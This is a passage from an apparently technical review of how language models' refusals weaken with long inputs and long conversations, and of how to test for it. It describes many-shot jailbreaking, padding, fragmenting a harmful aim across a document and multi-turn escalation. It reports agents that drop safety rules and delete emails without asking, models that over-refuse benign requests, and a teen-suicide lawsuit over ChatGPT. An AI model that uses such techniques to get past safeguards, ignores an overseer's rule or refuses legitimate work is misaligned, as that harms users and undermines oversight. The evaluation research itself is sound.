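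The researchers then trained against the attack directly. In one experiment they fine-tuned a model on harmless responses to many-shot prompts of up to ten shots, and tested it on prompts of up to 30. In another they replaced the usual harmlessness prompts in a smaller Claude 2.0 model's reinforcement learning with many-shot prompts, again of up to ten shots. In both cases the intercept rose, while the exponent and $K$ stayed about the same. Giving these prompts a larger share of the reinforcement-learning mix, up to half, made no qualitative difference. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for a general audience, concludes that fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak".

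After fine-tuning, the model already gave harmless answers without examples, so adding examples of harmless answers to the prompt no longer made such answers more likely. But adding examples of harmful answers still made harmful answers more likely, and the effect was as strong as before.

The exponent may be hard to change because models learn from harmful and ordinary examples through the same mechanism. Anil and colleagues found that performance on ordinary tasks, such as trivia and commonsense questions, follows the same kind of power law in the number of examples. If the mechanism is shared, training that flattens one curve might flatten the other and make the model worse at learning from legitimate examples. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also had larger exponents, so a good result on a small model shouldn't reassure anyone about a larger one.

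### Training on longer prompts

Meta reported a more optimistic result in its Llama 3 report, also from 2024. It added supervised examples in which the model behaves safely after seeing demonstrations of unsafe behavior. According to Meta, this largely neutralized the attack even at 256 shots, with little or no effect on over-refusal.

This doesn't clearly contradict Anil and colleagues, because Meta measured how often responses broke its safety policy and reports no exponent. A low violation rate at 256 shots could come from a flatter curve, or from the same curve with a much higher intercept. The many-shot benchmark is internal to Meta and has no benign counterpart, so the claim about over-refusal must rest on other tests.

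An outside test of one of Meta's smaller models, reported in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025), is less encouraging. The test used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters, while the model in Meta's published comparison has 405 billion. With the longest prompts tested, which had 28 or 48 shots, the smaller model gave inappropriate answers to between a fifth and nearly half of the requests in three harmful datasets, and it almost always insulted the user in a fourth dataset. Ackerman and Panickssery then fine-tuned it on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot prompts that ended in a proper refusal or a polite answer. Half of these prompts used imitation labels for the user's and assistant's turns, because an attacker might do the same if the host strips real labels from user input. The other training examples were ordinary conversations and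 number-sequence tasks, included to preserve general ability.

After this training, at least 96% of responses to the longest prompts were appropriate in every dataset. In three of the four datasets, the slope was roughly zero or slightly reversed, so further examples no longer made the harmful answer more likely. In the fourth, harmful answers still became more likely with more examples, and Ackerman and Panickssery projected that failures would begin at around 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. They give the model's context window as 8,192 tokens and treat prompts of that length as out of reach. But Llama 3.1 accepts 128,000 tokens, so the projection can be tested directly.

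The training did little harm to the model's other behavior. The trained model refused fewer benign requests that look harmful, and it did as well as before on a task that it could learn only from examples in the prompt. But the judge models rated the original model's style as better in long benign conversations.

The studies differ in how the length of the training prompts compares with that of the test prompts:

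| | Shots in training | Shots in testing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues | Up to 10 | Up to about 30 | Higher intercept, same exponent |
| Meta | Not reported | Up to 256 | Few violations, no exponent reported |
| Ackerman and Panickssery | 8 to 65 | Up to 48 | Flatter slope, or none |

Anil and colleagues tested prompts about three times as long as the ones they trained on, while Ackerman and Panickssery stayed within the lengths their training had covered. So the first experiment measures whether the training transfers to longer prompts, and the second mostly doesn't. This could explain the different results, but the imitation labels could also have contributed. Ackerman and Panickssery point to these labels and say that without them, the trained model did not generalize beyond its training set.

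The exponent is probably not a fixed property of language models. Long and varied training examples can flatten the curve over the range they cover, as one would expect if coverage is the problem. These studies don't establish whether the curve stays flat beyond that range. If it doesn't, the training has only moved the threshold to a point nobody has tested. That would still be a complete fix if the training covered the whole context window, but such coverage takes many tokens. A budget of 30 million tokens allows about 230 prompts of 128,000 tokens each.

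### How far the curve can be trusted

All of these projections assume that the power law continues beyond the data, but other curves also fit. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) fitted four formulas to results from seven open models on tests that included many-shot jailbreaking. The formulas' average errors were nearly the same, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

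One of the four treats the model as weighing evidence about which task it is doing. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, use a simple version with two modes of behavior, safe and harmful. After $n$ harmful examples, the probability of the harmful mode is

$$\Pr(\text{harmful} \mid n) = \sigma\left(\log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} + n\alpha\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

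where $\lambda$ is the probability of the harmful mode before any examples and $\alpha$ is the evidence each example adds. Safety training lowers $\lambda$. The parameters play roughly the same roles as the intercept and exponent in the power law, but the formula gives different advice about what training buys.

With invented values of 1% for $\lambda$ and 0.1 for $\alpha$, the harmful mode becomes as likely as the safe one after 46 examples. If better training cuts $\lambda$ to 0.01%, a test without examples shows a hundredfold improvement, but the number of examples an attacker needs only doubles, to 92. In the power-law example, by contrast, doubling $C$ multiplied the number of examples by ten. Extrapolations from short prompts could therefore differ greatly depending on the formula, and the fit to those prompts may not show which formula is right.

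To test which formula extrapolates better, Arora and colleagues trained small models on artificial data, fitted each formula to the first 5% of every curve, and used it to predict the rest. The Bayesian formula had an average error of 0.049, against 0.062 for the power law. This is a modest advantage in a toy setting, and they do not claim that language models are Bayesian learners.

More importantly, the formulas agree that enough in-context examples can bring harmful behavior back even after instruction tuning lowers its starting probability. Arora and colleagues found this pattern when they compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after tuning.

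### Length or harmful content

Most of these experiments lengthen the prompt by adding harmful examples, so length and harmful content increase together. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* They filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful exchanges, harmless exchanges, one repeated exchange, ordinary prose or meaningless filler. They then put 50 clearly harmful requests to several Llama and Qwen models.

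The attack's success rate depended more on the length of the context than on its content. It mainly followed the number of tokens, whether 128, 512 or 2,048 examples filled the window. In the Llama models, harmless exchanges weakened refusals at least as much as harmful ones did, and even meaningless text worked on Llama 3.1.

The main experiments opened with an instruction designed to make the model drop its usual rules. When the researchers used a safe instruction instead, the models mostly resisted, apart from a rise in harmful compliance near the maximum length. These results suggest that length weakens refusals when something else is already undermining them, not that length alone defeats them. Long inputs without hostile instructions or harmful examples, such as an agent's history, need separate tests.

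The results also fit poorly with a steady power law. Attack success typically peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length. Part of the disagreement may come from different measures, since Kim and colleagues counted successful attacks and Anil and colleagues mostly tracked probabilities. But an evaluator who tests only two or three lengths could happen to choose ones in the dip and conclude that the model is safe.

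Anil and colleagues' experiment with topics is evidence against the view that only length matters, because examples of discrimination failed where the same number of varied examples worked. Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage for varied topics. They suggest the results may differ because their examples came from public datasets, whereas Anil and colleagues used examples newly written by a model.

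Another possible explanation is that safety training changed which content matters. In the version of Llama 3.1 8B without instruction tuning, harmful examples were more effective than harmless ones. Instruction tuning made the model more resistant after harmful examples but less resistant after harmless ones. The training may have taught it to refuse after a series of harmful exchanges, rather than to keep refusing in long prompts generally. This is a guess based on one small model, but it is a good reason to test a repaired model on more than the kind of prompt used to repair it.

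### Models released in 2026

Recent models probably resist the plain version of the attack better than Claude 2.0 did, though the public evidence is thin. In *Involuntary In-Context Learning*, Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026) got no harmful answers from GPT-5.4 when they put a few harmful examples in plain question-and-answer form before the request. But five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0 either, so a test with so few can't show that newer models better resist larger numbers of examples.

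Zhang and colleagues report that, in several models that accept images as well as text, attacks still succeeded more often as the number of harmful examples grew. Their experiments included open models from the Qwen3-VL family, and results on such models don't establish how GPT-5.4 would respond to hundreds of examples.

The headline safety results in developers' system cards (the reports that accompany new models) mostly don't measure how a model responds to many in-context examples of harmful compliance. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 gives undesirable responses to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and that its multi-turn results are about as good as those of Mythos 5. It reports that Claude Sonnet 5 performs comparably to Sonnet 4.6 overall. A single-turn rate is close to the starting point of the many-shot curve, so it can't show how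 compliance changes as examples are added. A real conversation of a few turns doesn't reach the lengths at which earlier models failed.

When a model is tested through a hosted service, the provider's own defenses again affect the result. Anthropic said in 2024 that it had already deployed mitigations, and that its more successful methods classified or modified the prompt before the model received it. In one case, adding warning text cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

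### Running the test

A practical test starts with 0 shots, then 1, and keeps doubling the number until the prompt fills the deployment context window. If the evaluator knows the length of the longest prompt in the safety training, several steps should exceed it. Each longer prompt should contain all of the shorter one plus new examples, as in Ackerman and Panickssery's experiments, so that successive steps stay matched. Kim and colleagues repeated each experiment with five random orders of the examples, a sensible precaution because one unlucky order could distort a whole curve.

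The evaluator should test the same final requests after at least three kinds of preceding text, all with the same token count: harmful exchanges on varied topics, harmless exchanges, and neutral prose. If refusals weaken only after the harmful exchanges, the model is following their pattern. If refusals weaken equally after all three, length is the more likely cause, and training on harmful examples may not help much.

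The benign requests should include tasks that involve the harmful exchanges, such as sorting them by policy category for a moderation team. A model that refuses everything after 200 harmful exchanges would pass the safety test but be useless for that job.

Where the interface provides probabilities, the evaluator should record them along with the refusals. Some services don't provide them, which is why Anil and colleagues left Google's models out of their comparison. The evaluator can fit a curve to the probabilities from the shorter prompts and check its predictions against the longer ones. If the predictions fail inside the tested range, they shouldn't be trusted outside it. Even if they succeed, the evaluator should state the limit of the result, for example "no harmful answers to 300 requests at up to 512 shots, or 140,000 tokens", so that readers can compare it with the context window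 the product will offer.

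## Testing refusal in long documents and long agent histories

Most long inputs come from ordinary use rather than attacks. People give models contracts and case files, and an agent's record of its own work grows as it runs. People use "long context" to refer to three different things that could affect refusals in these settings. Length is the amount of text around a request. Distance is the amount of text between a request or a safety rule and the point where the model acts on it. Inference is needed when no single passage states the harmful aim, so the model can recognize it only by combining several passages.

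A test that adds text to a prompt can easily change two of these at once. Putting a 100,000-token file before the request increases only the length, while putting it after the request also increases the distance.

### Padding an agent's task

The 44 tasks that Hadeliya and colleagues padded with irrelevant text came from AgentHarm, a benchmark of multi-step harmful tasks with simulated tools. The padding ran to as many as 200,000 tokens. It consisted of random tokens, fiction, articles on related topics, or descriptions of other tasks, and it came either before or after the real task. The researchers used the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions, so that a failure would more likely come from the padding than from the task. With random tokens after the task, they found:

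| Model | Context window | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on benign tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Rose from about 5% to nearly 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell from about 80% (see below) | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Fairly stable, with a jump near the limit | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | High throughout, tested to 150,000 | Stable, tested only to 10,000 |

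The paper gives two incompatible refusal rates for Grok 4 Fast. According to the abstract, the rate fell to about 10% at 200,000 tokens, but according to the body it fell to half the original rate, which would be about 40%. Quoting either figure alone would hide the discrepancy.

The discrepancy matters less for safety than it seems, because at that length the model couldn't complete benign tasks either. The range from 5,000 to 50,000 tokens is more informative, because refusals had started to fall while the model could still complete tasks. Its score on harmful tasks in that range stayed close to the unpadded result.

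GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals look like a safety gain until one compares them with the benign tasks. Its harmful score fell to about a third of its original value, and a rough calculation suggests why. If lost ability halved the harmful score, as it halved the benign one, and the share of harmful tasks that the model didn't refuse fell from 95% to 60%, the new score would be

$$0.5 \times \frac{0.60}{0.95} \approx 0.32$$

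of the old one. On this estimate, lost ability did more than the refusals to reduce harm. An attacker could get the ability back by shortening the prompt. The refusals may not have much to do with harm either. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of them, and in a run with 800,000 tokens the refusal rate was lower than at 200,000 while ability kept falling.

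The padding used for these main results also lowered performance more than most real text does. GPT-4.1-nano completed more of the harmful tasks when the padding was fiction or related articles than when it was random tokens, and it completed the fewest when the padding described other tasks. As the padding grew, both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast lost ability more slowly if it came before the task, which suggests that the task's distance from the end of the prompt matters as well as the prompt's length. The researchers didn't test code or tool logs, which fill much of a real agent's context.

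### When models decline harmless questions

A model can decline to answer more often when the input is long, even if nothing in it is harmful. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models about an invented world described in 2,000 to 512,000 tokens of text. Some questions contained a false statement that the model should have corrected. Claude Haiku 4.5 never declined these questions at 2,000 tokens but declined 90% of them at 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5's rate rose from 15% to 79% at 512,000 tokens, while Gemini 3.5 Flash declined 35% at 256,000 and 25% at 512,000.

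These non-answers, typically replies that the text didn't contain enough information, are not safety refusals. But a judge that counts every non-answer as a refusal would show a large improvement in safety.

Haiku's results also show why a simple memory test is not enough to check ability. At 64,000 tokens, Haiku could still find almost any fact in the text when asked directly, yet it declined 70% of the questions with a false statement.

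### Safety rules far back in an agent's history

In agent work, a model should often stop because of a rule it was given much earlier, rather than because a request is harmful. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to ask before deleting any email. After many unrelated exchanges, the user asks the agent to go back to cleaning up the inbox, and the agent starts deleting without asking.

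Their design separates length from distance. Each of 103 scenarios has a short and a long history, and the user either repeats the rule when resuming the task or leaves it in the earlier history. For GPT-5.5 the results were:

| | Rule repeated with the task | Rule only in earlier history |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 89.3% safe, 1.0% unsafe | 90.3% safe, 1.0% unsafe |
| Long history | 88.7% safe, 1.0% unsafe | 76.3% safe, 12.4% unsafe |

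The percentages are shares of runs in which the agent completed the task safely or unsafely; in the remaining runs it didn't complete the task. The length of the history made almost no difference when the user repeated the rule, and an old rule caused no problem in a short history. The combination of a long history and an old rule lowered safe completion by about 13 percentage points. This interaction appeared in all seven models, ranging from 5 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 37 for the small Qwen3.5-4B. One older model, Llama 3.1 8B, also did badly in long histories when the user repeated the rule. Its unsafe completions rose from none to 17.5%.

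The long histories had only about 6,000 tokens, far fewer than the padding in Hadeliya and colleagues' experiments. But these histories contained 56 to 160 turns, so the number of turns may matter as much as the amount of text. The users were benign, so the test measures whether an agent keeps to a limit, not whether it refuses a harmful request.

A rule can also disappear from the history. Software for long agent runs often replaces older parts of the history with a summary, which is called compaction. *Governance Decay* (2026) attributes some unsafe tool calls to summaries that drop safety constraints, which is different from the model giving too little weight to a rule still in its context. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents never crossed the limits set for them, which the paper calls losing control, when they had the full history or a summary that kept those limits. When the summary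 omitted the limits, the rate was 87%. These violations aren't failures of safety training to transfer, because the agents no longer had the rule. To distinguish a missing rule from a failure of transfer, an evaluator has to save the exact text the model received.

Some systems compress the input into a shorter sequence of learned vectors instead of a written summary. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) found that in Mistral 7B, this compression cut refusals of harmful requests by up to 78% in relative terms compared with the original input, while refusals of safe requests stayed near zero.

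The content of an agent's history also matters. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) studied agents that retrieve records of their earlier tasks. These agents steadily became less safe, but not when the researchers replaced the records with extra instructions of the same length. An evaluator who padded a short prompt to the length of such an agent's history would have missed the problem.

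### Harm that the model has to infer

In the tests described so far, the harmful request or the safety rule was stated in the text. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested what happens when the harmful aim isn't stated outright. They gave 15 models the same 100 harmful aims in four forms. The explicit form contained the harmful request word for word, while the others contained two, three or four fragments, none of which stated the whole request. Every prompt ended with the same neutral question asking the model to describe the procedure. They presented the request or fragments alone, or placed them at random points in a book to make inputs of 16,000 or 64,000 tokens.

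A judge model scored each response from 1 to 5, and Fu and colleagues counted everything below 5 as safe. Partly harmful answers and failed attempts therefore count as safe, so these figures are not refusal rates:

| Input length | Explicit request | Two fragments | Three fragments | Four fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | 100% | 60% | 54% | 52% |
| 16,000 tokens | 96% | 46% | 43% | 40% |
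| 64,000 tokens | 95% | 45% | 41% | 40% |

Averaged over the three fragmented forms, the share of safe responses fell by about 58 percentage points from the best condition to the worst. Length alone accounts for about 5 of those points, and fragmentation without added text accounts for about 44. The other 8 or so appear only when fragmentation and length are combined. The small loss on explicit requests came largely from Gemini 3 Flash, which fell from 100% to 55%. The other 14 models still averaged 97% at 64,000 tokens.

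It would be wrong to conclude that length hardly matters for inferred harm, because the models differ a lot:

| Model | Explicit, no added text → 64,000 tokens | Inferred, no added text → 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% → 100% | 85% → 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% → 100% | 81% → 52% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 100% → 98% | 91% → 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% → 91% | 24% → 16% |

GPT-oss-120b's score fell 51 points in long inputs. GPT-4.1's fell only 8, but it was already low in short inputs. Including models that already fail in short inputs makes the average effect of length look smaller. All of these models date from 2025, so the pattern is more useful than the exact scores, and tests of newer models should check for it.

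The pattern held when Fu and colleagues tested three models on all 520 requests in the source dataset, AdvBench, and two models on 100 requests from another dataset, HarmBench. It also held for one model when the fragments came from a different generator.

However, the comparison between explicit and inferred harm has a confound. A model that complies with the explicit request must supply the harmful information itself, while a model given the fragments can partly restate the document, which already contains much of that information. Some of the 44-point gap may therefore come from models being more willing to summarize dangerous text than to produce it. Testing the same fragments with the aim stated openly would measure how much. Even if this accounts for much of the gap, the result matters for deployment, since summarizing documents is one of the main uses of long inputs.

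Fu and colleagues also gave three of the models harmless aims in fragments, and the models worked out 95–100% of them at every length. Probably few of the safe responses to harmful fragments, then, came from failing to put the pieces together. But when harmless requests were stated explicitly, GPT-oss-20b answered only 75% correctly at 64,000 tokens, so its 99% safety rate on explicit harmful requests may include some that it overlooked.

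The models can often recognize the harm when prompted to check for it. A system prompt telling the model to consider whether the combined information was harmful raised safe responses from 20% to 76% in GPT-4.1 and from 78% to 99% in GPT-5.2. It also raised GPT-5.2's refusals of benign but sensitive requests from 2% to 13%. More reasoning also helped in the models where the researchers could adjust it. These results fit the idea of mismatched generalization. The models are able to recognize the harm, but training mostly on openly harmful requests may not teach them to do so when they have to infer the request's aim.

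Passing a test with explicit harmful requests is weak evidence that a model can infer a harmful aim. Fu and colleagues tested two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, SafePATH and STAR-1, and both responded safely to every explicit request. When the models had to infer the aim, SafePATH responded safely in 82% of cases, STAR-1 in 55% and the original model in 34%. The safety-trained versions also refused 41% and 36% of benign requests, compared with 1.6% for the original.

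The distance between the fragments affected how often GPT-oss-120b responded safely, but their position in the document made little difference. At medium reasoning effort, the model gave safe responses in 86% of cases when the fragments were next to each other and 68% when they were spread through the text. Confining them to a quarter of the text was no better than spreading them throughout. Distance had almost no effect on GPT-oss-20b.

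### What to vary in a test

Existing benchmarks cover only parts of this. Two separate works are called LongSafety. One, by Lu and colleagues, is a benchmark of open-ended tasks with inputs that Hadeliya and colleagues put at about 5,000 tokens, which is short by current standards. The other, *LongSafety* (2024), by Huang and colleagues, includes a multiple-choice test with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. Choosing the safe option from a list is not the same as refusing, and the researchers shortened longer inputs by cutting text from the middle, which could remove the passage that made an input dangerous. A later version of the second work, *LongSafety* (2025), reports that combining long-context training with short safety examples is not enough to make a model safe on long inputs.

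There is very little public evidence on how models respond to harmful requests in contexts of several hundred thousand tokens. Eliav's test reaches 512,000 tokens but contains no harmful requests, and Hadeliya and colleagues' 800,000-token run used one small model that had already lost much of its ability. A developer that offers a million-token context window will have to produce most of the evidence itself.

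A reasonable plan varies four things:

| What to vary | Settings |
|---|---|
| Length | No added text, then 16,000, 64,000 and 256,000 tokens, or up to the deployment limit |
| Position | Request before or after the added text; fragments together or scattered |
| Kind of text | Neutral prose; real material from the product, such as contracts, code or tool logs |
| Explicitness | Aim stated alone; aim stated with the fragments; fragments only |

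Eliav's results show how changing the requests between lengths can mislead. Gemini 3.5 Flash's recall in one text format seemed to improve from 90% at 256,000 tokens to 100% at 512,000, but most of the questions were new at each length. A fixed set of questions showed no such improvement, so the new questions were probably easier.

Answering each benign counterpart should require text from the same places as answering the harmful version. The evaluator should count "not enough information" separately from refusals on grounds of harm. For agents, the evaluator should also compare a run that repeats the safety rule with one that leaves it only in the old history.

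The judge should see the original harmful request and the model's response, but not the long document. Fu and colleagues did this, so their judge didn't have to find the harm in 64,000 tokens of text. Safety classifiers also have trouble with long inputs, the subject of *LongGuard* (2026), so a judge that reads the whole document could miss more harm on the same inputs where the model misses it.

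The full plan has 39 combinations, because position and kind of text don't apply when there is no added text. Testing 100 harmful and 100 benign requests in each would take 7,800 runs and about 800 million input tokens, even if every run is a single response. Three-quarters of the tokens go to the longest inputs. Using only a quarter of the requests at that length would cut the total to about 350 million, but 25 matched pairs per combination are enough to detect only large drops.

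## Testing refusal over long conversations

A long conversation differs from a long document because the model wrote much of it. By turn 40 (counting a user's message and the reply as one turn), the input includes 39 of the model's own replies. Single-turn safety training has no examples of the model refusing a request after earlier replies of its own.

### OpenAI's statement and what followed

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that violates its safeguards. The model's parameters don't change during a conversation, so "degrade" here means that the same parameters produce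 different behavior when the input contains a long history. OpenAI confirmed that the problem exists but gave no rates.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI the same day for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). The suit alleges that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). OpenAI answered in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (ThePrint, *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen's death*). Both could be true, because a history with a hundred correct referrals can also contain harmful replies, which an average over all replies would hide. The parents also allege that OpenAI's systems detected the severity of the conversations but didn't end them (Fortune, 2025), which would mean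 that part of the failure lay outside the model.

OpenAI then announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would route some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model. In October 2025 it updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the behavior OpenAI wanted. The news site heise online reported an expected reliability of 95% in longer conversations.

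OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported further gains on deliberately difficult tests. Safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI gave no baseline rates, so a 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30%, which leaves a 70% failure rate, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves 10%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) is easier to interpret because it gives scores from before and after the update. The score for self-harm intent rose from 0.874 to 0.933. If the score is the share of acceptable responses, that share rose by about 7% and failures fell by nearly half.

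The May update also covers risks that build up over separate conversations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes, which OpenAI calls safety summaries, about earlier signs of serious risk. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In tests across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses improved by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm, but OpenAI again reported no baselines. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score is a concern because a wrong note could make ChatGPT treat a harmless request as suspicious. However, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday responses with and without the summaries.

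Safety summaries may let earlier chats affect a new chat under the same account, so an evaluator who needs independent attempts should use accounts with no history.

### Why a refusal might not last

There are three main explanations, and researchers have tested them to different degrees.

One explanation is that a model's earlier answers become evidence of how it behaves, much as the made-up answers do in many-shot jailbreaking. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) found that five-turn attacks succeeded in 54.7% of conversations overall, but in only 6.64% of those where the model's first reply was a refusal. This supports the explanation, but the evidence is observational. Models probably refuse the most blatant opening requests, and those attacks might have failed anyway. By contrast, *Useless but Safe?* (2026) found that conversations that began with a firm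 refusal ended up about as harmful as those that began with partial compliance.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports an experiment that put 60 questions to nine production models, changing only what came before each question. After one harmless exchange on the same topic, all nine models complied less often, by about 18 percentage points on average. Immediately after refusing an unrelated request, Claude Opus 5 complied 17 points more often and Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 30.5 points less often. Earlier turns can therefore change the answer to an identical request, but the direction can depend on the model, and a friendly opening doesn't necessarily weaken refusals. The questions asked for critical opinions about types of institutions and followed only a single exchange, so the results may not hold for harmful requests late in a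 long conversation.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) tested harmful requests after one benign exchange on a related topic. An internal signal associated with refusal still activated for 89.5% of them, compared with 93.0% without the exchange. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) studied longer conversations and found that mental-health risk typically accumulated over several turns in nine chatbots. Experiments that intervened at selected turns showed that the accumulation depended on the content of both the user's and the chatbot's messages.

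A second explanation is that intent emerges gradually, so no single message looks harmful enough to refuse. OpenAI gives this account in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) tested it by presenting the same harmful objective either in one query or spread over a simulated conversation. All three models gave much more harmful responses in the conversations. But the conversations also gave each model more chances to fail, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from gradual intent. The full build-up is often unnecessary. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) found that, on average, about half of the user's messages were enough to reproduce the result of a successful attack.

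The third explanation is that the training data contains no refusals after a long friendly exchange. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same requests, placing them after long conversations for only one copy. The closest evidence is from *TRACE* (Li, Li et al., 2026), which trained models on 400 single-turn examples and then tested them with seven kinds of multi-turn attack. In Qwen-3.6-27B, every standard training method in the comparison raised the average attack success rate, from 47% to between 55% and 59%. The paper's own method, which changes how much each part of a response counts in training, lowered it to 34%. If this result holds up, single-turn examples can improve safety in later turns, and the lack of multi-turn examples is only part of the problem.

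The paper reports the same seven multi-turn rates, to two decimal places, for the original Llama 3.1 8B and the original Qwen-3.5-27B, which suggests a copying error. The method increased the share of safe prompts that Llama 3.1 8B refused from 5.5% to 17.2%.

### Comparisons of one turn with many

The steepest decline comes from Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. They gave three open models one request for specialized medical advice and one for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a safety classifier labeled every reply. The share of safe replies fell as follows:

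| Model | Medical request: 1st → 6th → 51st reply | Weapons request: 1st → 6th → 51st reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90% → 46% → 28% | 100% → 55% → 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% → 43% → 22% | 100% → 61% → 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 85% → 38% → 15% | 100% → 52% → 36% |

The sixth-reply figures come from exploring every branch of short conversations, and the last figures come from 2,500 long conversations for each model and request. The experiment used only two requests, so it can't show how common such declines are. No one checked the classifier's labels by hand. Salmani and Lewis don't attribute the decline to length alone, because repetition, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies accumulate together.

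Other studies report smaller differences. In *SAGE* (2025), raising the limit on simulated conversations from five turns to seven increased unsafe responses from 5.7% to 7.9% across several model families. The rate rose from 5.5% to 6.2% for GPT-4o and from 6.6% to 11.5% for the Phi-3 family. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how often eight models refused harmful agent tasks in single-turn and multi-turn settings. The rates differed by about six percentage points on average. Four models refused more often in the single-turn setting and the other four in the multi-turn setting. The single-turn and multi-turn evaluations were built independently, so the comparison is rough.

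Comparisons are harder to interpret when the single-turn and multi-turn tasks differ. In *DistressBench* (2026), models averaged 0.742 on single-turn crisis-support tasks and 0.685 on multi-turn ones, but the multi-turn tasks may be harder. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), average scores on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.73, but some models' rankings changed considerably. GLM-4-32B ranked sixth on single-turn tasks and first on multi-turn ones, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth. A company that used single-turn scores to pick the safest model could therefore pick the wrong one for conversations.

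### How much is just repeated attempts?

A 40-turn conversation gives a model 40 chances to fail. If each reply has at least probability $p$ of being the first unsafe one, given that the earlier ones were safe, then the probability of at least one unsafe reply in $T$ turns is at least

$$1-(1-p)^T$$

If each reply has a 2% chance of being unsafe ($p$) and the conversation lasts 40 turns ($T$), the chance of at least one unsafe reply is 55%, even if the conversation doesn't weaken refusals. A test that compares a single-turn attempt with "any unsafe reply in 40 turns" would therefore report a large multi-turn effect even if there were none.

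Repeating a harmful request can be enough to get a harmful answer. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) sent a model 50 harmful requests, repeating each one unchanged in 100 separate attempts. Manual inspection found that about 42% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Counting any response without a refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak raised the figure to 100%, partly because this included incoherent text.

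Multi-turn attack results also depend on how many tries the attacker gets. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods with up to 50 interactions each, then with at most 10 interactions, fewer retries and no restarts. Success rates for three methods fell by 12 to 36 percentage points, depending on the method and model. The other two changed by less than eight points. So a large part of some reported multi-turn effects comes from extra search. The experiment can't establish that repetition explains most of the effect, because it didn't include a comparison with the same number of independent single-turn attempts.

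Salmani and Lewis measured the share of safe replies at each point in the conversation and found that it fell over time. Repetition doesn't easily explain this, because independent attempts at the same request would leave that share roughly constant, even as the chance of at least one failure rose. The simulated user might have become more persuasive, although the classifier generally rated that user's later messages as safer. The conversations also continued after the first unsafe reply, so some of the decline may reflect models that kept giving unsafe replies after their first one.

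A study of a related behavior suggests that much of the change can happen early. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) pushed eight models up to three times to adopt a user's answer. In 84% of the cases where a model had adopted the answer by the end, the change began right after the first push. If refusals follow the same pattern, a test of two or three turns would catch many failures, but Salmani and Lewis found further declines long after that.

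### Running the test

The most useful comparison has five arms. For a 40-turn deployment test, they are:

| Arm | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | The harmful request once, in a new chat |
| Repeated attempts | The same request in 40 new chats |
| Reworded attempts | The conversation's 40 user messages, each rewritten to make sense alone and sent in a new chat |
| Friendly history | 39 harmless exchanges, then the harmful request |
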